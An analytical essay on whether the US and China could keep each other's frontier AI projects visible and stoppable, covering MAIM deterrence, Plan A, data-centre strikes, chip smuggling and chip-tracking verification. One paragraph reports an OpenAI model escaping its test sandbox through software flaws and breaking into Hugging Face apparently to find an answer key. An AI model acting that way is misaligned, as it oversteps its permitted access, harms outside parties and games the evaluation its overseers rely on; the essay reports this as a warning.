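# Can rival states keep each other's AI development both visible and easy to shut down?

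## Why would rivals want AI projects that can be seen and switched off?

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence, and neither trusts the other to show restraint. To manage that competition, some researchers propose that each state be able to see into the other's AI projects and stop them. The proposal has two main versions. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, sets out Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, states would sabotage any rival's bid to dominate through AI, and the expectation of sabotage would discourage such bids. The other version is Plan A, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a research non-profit. Under Plan A, the two governments would agree to open their projects to each other, and each would be able to destroy the other's newly built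 computing capacity if the agreement collapsed. Both versions depend on the hardware behind modern AI being bulky, expensive and hard to hide.

### The hardware behind a frontier model

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Developers find the weights through training, in which the model makes predictions about huge amounts of data and an algorithm keeps adjusting the weights to improve the predictions. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. Developers do both on specialised processors called AI chips, and the research organisation Epoch AI notes in *AI Chip Users* that they also need large numbers of these chips for research. The chips' processing power is called compute. To add up chips of different makes, analysts use the H100-equivalent, which Epoch AI's *Introducing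 the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines as the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip.

The proposals for stopping AI projects concentrate on chips because chips, unlike model weights, can't be copied. Weights are a file, so a spy who copies them has the model, and deleting one copy achieves little while another exists. Someone has to manufacture, ship, house, power and cool every chip, and a state without enough chips can do little with a stolen model.

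The leading AI data centres of mid-2024 each held about 100,000 H100-equivalents. By June 2026 a single site in Memphis, Tennessee, held about 1.1 million, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), with 946 megawatts of power capacity for its computing equipment and a capital cost of about $35.8 billion. San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts spending on compute clusters by America's biggest technology companies this year at about $670 billion, or about 2 per cent of US GDP.

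Ownership of AI compute is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The United States has received 72 per cent of the compute added since 2022 and China about 10 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records and production data. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, can design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories can make them.

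Outsiders can estimate much of this from satellite photographs. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) tracks a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia by combining such photographs with company disclosures and data on chips. Analysts judged that the first building was running in June 2025 partly because the fans on its cooling towers left coloured streaks in the image. For another building, in May 2026, the evidence included cars parked out front. The analysts estimate power from the visible cooling equipment, and compute from the power and the type of chip. They put the campus at 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts by August 2026. That is about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, against roughly 0.85 in Memphis. A site that runs on Huawei's chips therefore needs well over twice the power for the same compute and gives off correspondingly more heat, which makes it harder to conceal.

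These numbers are rough. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about 80 per cent of the organisation's power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find. Photographs also reveal very little about how a site is used, because a hall of chips serving chatbot customers looks much like one training a more capable successor. Telling them apart requires verification, meaning checks that give one state confidence that another is keeping to agreed rules.

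Controlling compute is useful only while powerful AI needs a lot of it. When the AI Futures Project announced Plan A on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that researchers might well discover and publish a learning algorithm efficient enough to reach superhuman ability on modest hardware. Another replied that around 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale, so small laboratories are unlikely to find such an algorithm first. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, accepts the objection for the long run. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, states that distrust each other can no longer make a cheat-proof deal, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. On that view, controlling chips works for only a limited number of years.

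### What the rivals are afraid of

The fear behind these proposals is of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and build better AI systems, which then do the research faster still. This would end in superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. An ordinary commercial or military advantage would hardly justify letting a rival shut down one's data centres. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI* that AI systems are increasingly integral to research at the leading companies, and that some observers take this as evidence that full automation is coming. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote Plan A, gave the end of 2028 as his median estimate for the full automation of AI research in a July 2026 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the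 ending*.

One danger is that a single state pulls far ahead in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that such a state could develop new weapons faster than anyone could answer them, and might even neutralise its rivals' nuclear forces. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics of MAIM, doubt that any state could gain such a lead, since American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a lead of months could become unbridgeable once machines do the research. Forecasts of how far the gap would widen differ a lot, but the logic of deterrence does not depend on them being right, because a government that believes its rival is about to gain total superiority has a reason to act even if it is mistaken.

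The other danger is that nobody controls the result. In one small example, OpenAI was testing one of its most advanced models on a very hard hacking exercise when the model exploited unknown software flaws to escape its test environment and broke into a separate company, Hugging Face, apparently in search of the answer key. Its goal seems to have been only a good score. Kokotajlo worries about later systems with longer-term goals, such as running a corporation or winning a war, whose failures would be correspondingly larger. Loss of control threatens the leading state's allies as much as its enemies, and its own population too, so all of them have an interest in stopping such a project.

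### The argument for deterrence by sabotage

The case for MAIM starts from the premise that a state cannot rely on a rival's promise to use superintelligence peacefully. Hendrycks and Khoja give the example of Russia, which would not trust American assurances. A state will therefore see a rival's project as a threat to its survival, and will prefer to disrupt it rather than wait for the outcome.

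The next step in the argument is that rivals can wreck a bid for dominance. Frontier data centres are hard to put underground because they are so large and give off so much heat. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could cut off supplies of the best chips for months or years. A developer who stopped to fix all these weaknesses would fall behind. So a government considering a bid for dominance should expect others to wreck it, and should hold back.

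In March 2026 Iranian drones struck Amazon-owned data centres in the United Arab Emirates and another facility in Bahrain. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026) calls this the first deliberate physical attack on private-sector data centres in military history. The strikes show that a state will attack such buildings in wartime, but they are much weaker evidence about how long an attack would set back a whole AI programme, or whether a state would launch one in peacetime against a nuclear power.

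The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side could still devastate the other after absorbing a first strike. But MAIM relies on sabotaging a rival's project before it succeeds, rather than on threatening retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this sabotage to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that the threat can therefore work even if the saboteur cannot be identified. They also present MAIM as a stopgap that would serve for some years, until states can move to something they can verify.

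An incentive to sabotage is dangerous on its own, because a state with poor intelligence may strike too early or attack a harmless project. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore adds stabilising measures. States would tell each other how they would escalate, so that rivals see a minor disruption as a warning rather than the start of a war. They would build AI infrastructure far from population centres, so that an attack would harm fewer people. They would also allow some transparency into data centres, so that fewer decisions rest on guesswork. The paper also identifies fully autonomous AI research as an activity that should provoke disruption.

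Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and colleagues found a weak point in this argument. A state threatened with sabotage loses its project if it halts, and loses nothing more if it carries on and is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a rival that refuses to halt, because it pushes that rival towards less risky methods, forces it to spend on protection, and exposes its intentions to everyone else. They also doubt that any state would press on regardless once it foresaw such a response. The reply is reasonable, but it supports a much weaker claim than assured malfunction, namely that the threat can usefully slow and steer a determined rival.

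### Plan A

Plan A tries to address the same fears by agreement. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as, at the most basic level, an arms control deal. Its authors recommend it but put the chance of anything like it happening at 5 to 20 per cent. In the scenario, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Each country declares its compute and lets the other inspect it. New training runs pause while the governments negotiate, then resume more slowly under common rules. Companies publish what they do in the data centres where they train models, including the designs and training methods, but data centres that serve customers keep their users' privacy. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that AI companies should be open about "everything but the model weights". With open research and no intelligence explosion under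 way, several companies in several countries could reach similar levels of capability, so no single project would have a commanding lead.

The plan's most unusual provision covers what happens if the agreement collapses. The world would keep building data centres during a slowdown in research, so a race that resumed after some years would start with perhaps ten or a hundred times the compute. In Kokotajlo's example, a developer that is one year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only one month away by 2033, given more chips and several years of further progress. A failed deal could therefore leave everyone worse off than no deal. To prevent this, each side would be able to destroy the compute that the other had built since signing, an arrangement known as mutually assured compute destruction. Chips might stop working unless they kept receiving a code from the rival country, or each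 country might put its new data centres on foreign soil within the other's reach. Either way, both sides would fall back to roughly the compute they had before the deal.

### Sabotage suffered and vulnerability accepted

Under MAIM, states do not agree to expose their AI projects. Each has strong reasons to hide and harden its own project, and to keep its methods of attack secret, because a rival can fix a weakness it knows about. Neither side can then be sure what the other is able to do, which weakens deterrence by making threats harder to believe. Under Plan A, each state helps install the off-switch for its own project, so both sides know the switches exist and can test them in advance. But they need a reason to sign the agreement and a way to ensure that neither quietly disables its switch afterwards.

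The two arrangements also put different things at risk. Sabotage targets one threatening project, and the saboteur's own data centres may survive. Compute destruction is meant to be mutual and to strike only what each side has built since the deal, so a government that used it would have to assume that its own new data centres would be destroyed next.

According to Hendrycks and Khoja, a MAIM regime keeps rival projects "visible and vulnerable to each other", and states already exposed in this way have a motive to replace spying and sabotage with inspections. An agreement may come about this way. But governments may instead respond to early spying and sabotage by burying their data centres and guarding them better, which would make later inspection harder.

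With or without a treaty, mutual exposure can restrain a rival only under four conditions:

1. The project can be seen. The rival must be able to find the chips, and the project must be legible, that is, open enough to inspection for the rival to tell what it is doing.
2. The project can be stopped, for long enough to matter.
3. The rival would choose to stop it in time. A switch that no government dares to use deters nobody.
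4. The power to stop it is not abused, whether to steal secrets, to extort concessions or to cripple an economy.

These conditions conflict with one another. An inspector who can recognise a forbidden training run from its logs may also learn from them how to build a better model. Kokotajlo wants destroying compute to be very damaging to whoever orders it, so that no government can threaten it over something like a tariff. But the prospect of that damage also gives a government reason to hesitate when it sees a real intelligence explosion beginning, and by then it may have only months to decide.

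## How easily can a state stop a rival's AI project without an agreement?

The Iranian drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in March 2026 are the closest thing to a real test of whether AI infrastructure is easy to sabotage. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), Amazon's cloud division said the strikes had damaged buildings and disrupted power, and that firefighting had caused water damage. Two of the three groups of data centres in the company's UAE region went offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Six months later, Amazon gave up on some of the sites, according to Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026).

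A state can use drones to put a data centre out of use for a long time, but stopping the organisation that owns it is harder. Amazon plans to spend $220 billion on infrastructure this year, according to Haranas (2026) in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, and that pays for a great deal of capacity elsewhere. Hendrycks and Khoja's claim is about whole AI programmes, so the relevant measure is how much time the owner loses.

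How much delay a saboteur needs depends on its aim. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, put China only about six months behind the United States as of 2025. A Chinese government that only wanted to catch up might be content with a year's delay, provided its own projects survived. One that wanted to prevent superintelligence altogether would have to keep renewing the delay. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China will come to expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 per cent chance that it would then inflict a delay of at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The product of these estimates is about 25 per cent. They are one researcher's judgements, but they suggest that even on a sympathetic reading of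 MAIM, successful sabotage is far from "assured".

### Hacking, insiders, supply chains and strikes

| Method | Likely delay | Can the saboteur repeat it? | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Probably short for any one attack; nobody has a good estimate | Less easily each time, as defenders repair weaknesses | Low at first, but high if the damage is severe |
| Insiders | Unknown; depends on what the insider can reach | Until the developer restricts access | Low while the state can deny involvement |
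| Supply-chain pressure | Months to years, if it starts early | Yes, though the target looks for substitutes | Low for export controls, very high for a blockade or an attack on factories |
| Physical strikes | From very little to a few years | Only by continuing to attack | Very high |

States already use cyber operations, but *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that these would slow an AI project rather than stop it. Developers track a model's performance during training, so they would probably notice interference and could return to a copy saved before it began. Malicious software can also break equipment. The best-known example, Stuxnet, destroyed centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, but probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. AI chips would probably be harder to damage this way, because they sit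 at many sites, differ in design and belong to different companies, and an operator who notices an attack can turn off the power.

Each attack also reveals the flaw it exploited. After a few serious incidents, companies would probably disconnect their most sensitive clusters from outside networks, which would make further attacks harder.

Delaney also suggests that China could plant hidden malicious code in American models, or merely claim to have done so. Training would finish on time, but the US military might not dare to rely on the models. Since a rival most fears the other side gaining a military advantage, this could help China more than delaying the training by a few months.

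Governments tolerate a lot of hacking, but only within limits. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

The evidence about insiders mostly concerns spying. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that Chinese intelligence is known to use people with family or financial ties to mainland China, including US citizens, as sources. This is a good reason to expect theft but a weaker one to expect lasting sabotage, because someone who can copy a file may have no means of stopping a project for long. Companies can also screen staff more strictly, and insiders may matter less as AI systems take over more of the research and checking.

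Supply-chain pressure is slow, but a government can keep it up for years. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips. China's best response is to restrict exports of rare earths and other processed materials, whose supply it dominates, but the United States could get much of this material from Australia, Canada and its own mines. Trade restrictions like these rarely start wars, but a blockade of Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the chips for American AI, might well start one.

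### How long would destroying compute delay a rival?

A quantitative model from 2026 estimates how easily a state could stop a rival's AI project with physical strikes. It starts from the *effective compute* that a developer needs to reach a milestone, such as superintelligence or an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers. Effective compute is physical compute adjusted for the efficiency of algorithms. If a new algorithm halves the computation needed for the same performance, the effective compute of every chip doubles.

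The model then calculates when each country would reach the milestone. It takes the growth of the world's compute from a forecast by the researcher Romeo Dean, and its distribution across sites from Epoch AI's data on computing clusters. China's holdings are harder to trace. Its share starts at about 14 per cent of the total and falls to 9 per cent by the date of the strike, on the assumption that the United States partly closes off imports, smuggling and remote access to foreign chips. The model uses the AI Futures Project's model of software progress to estimate how compute improves algorithms, since researchers need chips for their experiments and, increasingly, for the AI systems that help to run them. Finally, it removes some of the compute and recalculates the date, and the delay is the difference between the two dates.

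In the minimal scenario, the attacker hits either the largest data centres or the chip supply chain. Most of a country's AI compute is in a few dozen sites. But destroying 50 to 90 per cent of it delays superintelligence very little, because the amount of new compute grows every year.

Suppose, using round numbers that are not the model's own, that a country has 100 units of compute and doubles its stock every year. A strike destroys 90 units. The 100 new units already due in the following year still arrive, so the country ends that year with 110 units instead of 200. Another 200 arrive in the second year, bringing it to 310 instead of 400. That puts it about four and a half months behind where it would have been without the strike.

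If the attacker spares the data centres but stops the supply of new chips, the country has 100 units after two years instead of 400. In the model, too, the longest delay from attacking chip production is nearly ten times the longest delay from attacking data centres. At most about ten plants make and package the most advanced AI chips, and losing them would probably remove more than 90 per cent of future compute for years.

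An attack on chip production achieves most when AI is still weak. A country that needs 1,000 units of computing power and has 100 depends almost entirely on chips that haven't been made yet, while a country that already has 900 barely needs the factories any more. A government would therefore have to risk a war based on a forecast, because most of the necessary chips are already running by the time powerful models provide real evidence of danger.

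The medium scenario combines both kinds of attack. This adds little to the maximum delay, but it lets a state strike later and still be effective, because a country that has lost its installed chips depends on new ones again.

In the maximal scenario, the attacker destroys 90 per cent of existing compute and the chip factories, and then destroys 90 per cent of the new compute that comes online each month. This works much better than a single wave of attacks because extra compute brings diminishing returns, so each loss does more harm when less compute remains. But the attacker would have to bomb another state's territory every month indefinitely, and in the cases that matter most, that state has nuclear weapons.

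Across all these scenarios, the modeled delay is very roughly one to five years. An attack in the last year of development delays superintelligence by no more than three years in any scenario.

The defender can undo much of the delay by pooling its remaining chips in an emergency. A country's leading AI developer normally uses less than half of the country's AI chips, and many of those are busy serving customers. In the model, the government can give the leading company nine-tenths of the surviving compute and of all later additions, and the company then uses all its compute for research. If this happens in the same month as a medium strike, it nearly cancels the delay. After a weaker attack, such as one on the supply chain alone, the leading company can end up with more compute than it would have had in peacetime, so a Chinese blockade of Taiwan meant to slow American AI might speed up the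 leading project.

A strike would also be much harder for China than for the United States. American compute is many times larger, so China would have more sites to hit, and Chinese forces are less able to operate far from home. China relies heavily on Nvidia chips, bought legally or smuggled, so attacking the factories that make them would damage its own AI programme. If the United States then retaliated in kind, China would be further behind than before. This is a problem for MAIM, because the state that is behind has the strongest motive for sabotage.

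### How much weight can the model bear?

Some of its assumptions make strikes look less effective than they might be. It assumes that the defender keeps building on its original schedule, whatever the cost, although investors and insurers would probably avoid data centres once a foreign power had started bombing them. It also assumes that the attacker targets only chips and the plants that produce them, which makes rebuilding easier because the makers of memory and chipmaking machinery survive. It treats better algorithms as equally helpful at every scale, but a country with few chips left might be unable to use, or even discover, improvements that need large clusters. Finally, it assumes that the government pools nine-tenths of the surviving chips at once, which would be very hard to organise during a war.

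Other assumptions favour the attacker. The model takes the percentage destroyed as given, so it leaves out failed attacks, air defences and hidden sites. It also assumes that compute will remain concentrated in very large data centres. If developers spread their chips out, an attacker would have to hit many more targets to destroy the same percentage. The model's conservative figure is already several dozen targets, counting data centres and chip plants together.

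The speed of software progress probably matters more than any of these. If AI research accelerates itself as quickly as it does in the model, a damaged project needs fewer chips each month, which keeps the delay below three years. With slower progress, the same strike would cause a longer delay, so I would not rely heavily on the three-year ceiling.

The finding about single waves of strikes on data centres is more robust because it depends on little more than continued growth in the defender's chip supply.

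War games offer weak support for the same conclusion. MIRI's essay describes two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret, slowing both sides without stopping either. David Abecassis, who wrote the essay, had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberwarfare or even physical strikes halted AI development. However, the sample is small, and a game's results depend on what its players and referees believe about sabotage.

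### The dispute over feasibility

Wildeford and Delaney had already argued that sabotage makes a poor deterrent. In their account, nuclear deterrence works because an attack is unmistakable, the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it, and enough of the victim's weapons will survive and reach their targets. AI offers much less certainty because progress is gradual, developers may hide or disperse their projects, and AI could help an attacker disguise its identity. A developer who loses a data centre can rebuild it or train somewhere else. If a government isn't confident its sabotage will work, it has less reason to risk the consequences, which makes the threat less credible to its rival.

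Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this is the wrong standard because MAIM relies on pre-emption rather than retaliation. They add that nuclear deterrence has lasted even though real conditions have often strained its assumptions.

Pre-emption has to stop the rival's project to work, while retaliation hurts an enemy even if it doesn't undo the original attack. Strategists call the threat to stop a project deterrence by denial, and the threat to inflict losses elsewhere deterrence by punishment. MIRI's essay argues that if sabotage can only delay a project, a state that wants to deter a determined rival will have to threaten punishment too, including attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Such threats carry a much greater risk of war.

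Their other argument, that a developer who stops to protect its data centres will fall behind, is stronger, at least for now. Delaney lists the same consideration, noting that compute is very centralised and that defending it might give China time to catch up. But the argument would weaken after the first successful attack, because the government that lost data centres would then have a strong reason to pay for better defences.

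Some American strategists already want those defences. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, recommends making the country's AI ecosystem more resilient, partly so that conflict cannot disrupt American progress. But Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. The United States would probably struggle to follow both recommendations very far.

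Hardening AI projects against attack would also remove a rival's milder options first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became highly resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, deterrence would rest on missiles alone, which would risk nuclear escalation. A rival also does not know how the target would respond to an attack. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for the United States to commit itself to specific responses, such as economic sanctions, if a state attacks its AI infrastructure, and treats the lack of such a strategy as a significant gap.

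Even a successful strike might cause a delay that does little good. The attacked state would probably move its project into protected military sites, prioritize weapons research and trust the attacker less. Safety researchers would have a year or two more, but they would be working in a country preparing for the next attack.

### What an agreement would have to add

A state with good enough weapons can destroy a rival's compute but cannot easily stop the rival from replacing it. An agreement would be useful mainly for preventing that replacement.

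New chips matter most. In the strike model, only continual destruction holds a rival back for long, and without an agreement that means continual war. If each chip came under inspection when it left the factory and had an off-switch before anyone used it, a state could cut off a rival's new compute without bombing anything. Plan A's compute destruction also addresses new chips, because it applies to whatever each side has built since the deal.

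It would leave the older chips in place, however, and a government could pool them as soon as the agreement collapsed. Negotiators would therefore have to decide how much old compute each side may keep and how quickly one project could take it over. Better algorithms are even harder to control, because researchers can't be made to forget them. An agreement could only slow the research that produces them, or set its compute limits low enough to still work after several years of algorithmic improvement.

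All of this depends on knowing how many chips the other side has. A government with a large hidden stock would still have it after all its declared chips had stopped working.

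## Can rivals find all of each other's AI chips?

The United States already tries to keep Nvidia's most advanced chips out of China, but large numbers get there anyway. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

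Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total at about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is roughly a third of China's compute and 3 per cent of the world's.

Epoch AI's analysts estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. First, they added up the chips described as diverted or missing in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false allegations, chips that never reached China and smuggling that nobody noticed. Second, they multiplied the number of Chinese vendors by the volume each one sells. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000. The weakest input is the share of smuggling that is detected. The analysts assume 25 per cent but allow anything from 10 to 80, based partly on detection rates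 for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The think tank CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone. That figure is consistent with Epoch AI's, but it offers only modest support because Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method.

Two cases make up more than four-fifths of the alleged total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips through a front company. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose purchases from Nvidia came up repeatedly at the Senate hearing (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at its sites. Nobody has publicly established where the other 50,000 are, and Epoch AI's model allows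 for the possibility that none went to China.

Under an agreement, Beijing could offer an amnesty to any owner who declared these chips. Most of the buyers are probably businesses with no strong reason to hide them, since reselling the chips is legal inside China. But a government that wanted a secret stock would start with these chips, because the manufacturer's records list them as being somewhere else.

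### Ways of finding chips

| Method | Does it need the rival's consent? | What does it miss? |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, power and permit data | Not for images; other data only where the rival publishes it or spies obtain it | Small sites, and chips inside buildings with another purpose |
| Sales and factory records | Yes, except for a state's own companies | Smuggled and resold chips |
| Declarations | Yes | Whatever the owner leaves out |
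| On-site counts | Yes | Undeclared sites |
| Location checks on chips | Yes, because operators must keep the chips connected | Most older chips, and any chip that stops answering |
| Inspectors at chip factories | Yes | Chips that left before the inspectors came, and secret factories |

Satellite images are the only method on this list that a state can use freely against an unwilling rival. Epoch AI's database of data centres covered 26 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of March 2026 and an estimated 44 per cent, at 86 sites, by September, according to its *AI data centers*. The rest isn't necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI is still adding sites, and a government has better satellites and its own spies. But a state that wants to hide chips will avoid conspicuous buildings. Computing power equal to 100,000 H100s needs about 85 megawatts at the Memphis site's power consumption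 per chip, or about 210 megawatts with Huawei's chips. A single building that used that much power would be fairly easy to notice, but if the chips were split among twenty buildings, each would need only 4 to 11 megawatts.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking the chips themselves rather than relying on finding secret data centres. Developers are getting better at distributed training, in which chips at several sites train one model together, so a covert project may not need a large site. The chip supply chain, however, is narrow enough to monitor.

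A search for a rival's AI chips would start with sales records, but outsiders can't reconstruct those precisely. Most of the estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares a count of the chips China has obtained with an estimate of what its companies need to train and serve their models. This comparison helps check the commercial total, but the estimate of companies' needs would miss a covert project, which serves no customers and publishes no models.

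Governments could do much better by ordering companies to disclose their sales records. Washington can do this with Nvidia and Beijing with Huawei, so each would need the other's help to get a complete set. Even complete records trace a chip only to its last recorded owner. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), by C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, lists chip contracts at Chinese universities, including one that has supplied a ship-design institute owned by a state defence manufacturer. American rules already require exporters to trace end users down the supply chain, but C4ADS finds gaps in enforcement.

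On-site counts can begin as soon as governments allow them. Inspectors would visit each declared data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Comparing the count with sales records, as Nvidia did in its checks on Megaspeed, reveals how many chips are missing but not where they went. Declarations help even if a government lies in them, because finding a single undeclared cluster then proves a violation, whatever the chips were for.

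Location checks would let inspectors track chips without visiting them. A server with a known position sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key that no other chip has. No signal can travel faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes four milliseconds, the chip must be within about 600 kilometres of the server. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's location. An operator can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer.

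Location checks reveal only a chip's general location, which makes them easier for a state to accept. But a government could defeat them by extracting the chip's cryptographic key and having another device answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart therefore expect the checks to require either new chips with better protection against tampering or a similarly protected second processor beside each existing chip. Similar hardware could also carry an off-switch.

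Inspecting factories makes most of the searching for hidden chips unnecessary. Plan A puts auditors from both countries in the few plants that make advanced chips, where they check that every new chip goes to a licensed data centre. A government could still try to build a secret factory, but that is a much larger project than hiding finished chips. Scher and Thiergart also expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well, since secret factories and data centres both need staff.

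### Two estimates for Plan A

The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could trace about 98.5 per cent of existing chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary of the reasoning, most chips are in data centres too large to hide, and investigators could trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

The smuggling evidence makes this look optimistic. If 3 per cent of the world's compute had entered China illegally by the end of 2025, investigators would have to find half of that compute inside China to account for 98.5 per cent of the total, even if they traced every other chip. They might manage that with Beijing's help. Smuggled chips will also become a smaller share of the total as the stock grows, unless smuggling grows just as fast.

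The project separately estimates that a competent covert Chinese effort could divert about 0.5 per cent of world compute. This is its median estimate, so it considers a larger diversion as likely as a smaller one. It expects the figure for an American effort to be similar but has studied that case less.

The 1.5 per cent is the share of chips missing from the records, some of which may be broken, forgotten in a warehouse or scattered among owners with no ties to any government. The 0.5 per cent is the share that one government could gather and use in secret. It might include chips that investigators believed they had traced, so it shouldn't be treated as a third of the 1.5 per cent. China has about a tenth of the world's compute, so 0.5 per cent of the world's total is about 5 per cent of China's chips. To run a secret project that large, China would have to hide much more than 1.5 per cent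 of its own chips, or get more from abroad.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* gives a world total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of March 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that quarterly additions have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, which suggests a total of roughly 40 million by December. In Plan A's scenario, the total is about 200 million at the start of 2029.

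| World stock (H100-equivalents) | 1.5 per cent untraced | 0.5 per cent diverted | 100,000 hidden, as a share of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.2 million (March 2026) | 303,000 | 101,000 | 0.5 per cent |
| About 40 million (December 2026, extrapolated) | 600,000 | 200,000 | 0.25 per cent |
| 200 million (scenario, start of 2029) | 3 million | 1 million | 0.05 per cent |

OpenAI used about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A covert project with 0.5 per cent of the March stock would have had about as much compute as OpenAI had in late 2023, and its algorithms would have been several years more advanced.

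The last column shows that ruling out a fixed hidden amount gets harder as the world's stock of chips grows. If 100,000 H100-equivalents are dangerous, inspectors could lose track of at most one chip in 200 in March 2026, but only one in 2,000 by the start of 2029. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025. At that pace, an error rate that is acceptable now would be three times too large in a year.

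Most of this extra burden falls on new chips. The number of chips that went missing before the agreement won't grow, and those chips will gradually wear out. So inspectors could tolerate fairly rough accounting of the old stock if their records of new production were almost perfect. Signing earlier would also help, since fewer chips would have left the factories untracked.

### Would a small hidden project matter?

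Supporters of Plan A can reply that inspectors don't need to find every chip. In Plan A's scenario, a covert project has roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents, while open projects use roughly 100 million for AI research, or 200 times as many. If research speed is proportional to compute, the covert project would take 200 years to do what the open projects could do in one. If speed rises with the square root of compute, it would take about 14 years, and if it rises with the fourth root, just under four.

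A small covert project is therefore dangerous only if AI progress needs little compute. But in that case, without an agreement, the open projects would probably have caused an intelligence explosion even sooner, because they have far more compute. So the possibility of a small hidden project is a weak reason to prefer a race.

This is a good argument for signing an agreement but a weaker one for feeling safe under it, because the agreement is meant to slow the open projects. If the rules keep them to a tenth of the speed they could reach, the covert project is still slower than they are in the square-root case, but more than two and a half times as fast in the fourth-root case. The open projects could overtake it once their governments lifted the limits, but those governments would first have to discover that they were in a race and then abandon the caution that had led them to sign.

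Growth in legal compute makes chips harder to count, but it also makes a hidden stock less significant. Under Plan A, a hidden stock of 100,000 chips is a small fraction of what the other side could use, whereas it might be the largest stock anywhere if the world had dismantled its chip industry.

This argument weakens as algorithms improve. If algorithms double in efficiency every year, after seven years 100,000 chips can do work that would take 12.8 million today. The AI Futures Project calculates that a covert project with the missing 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, but that depends on algorithms improving slowly enough. Plan A's regulators would therefore try to improve capability mostly by adding compute, which inspectors can guard, rather than by developing new algorithms, which anyone can copy. They would also favour algorithms that work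 only at large scale.

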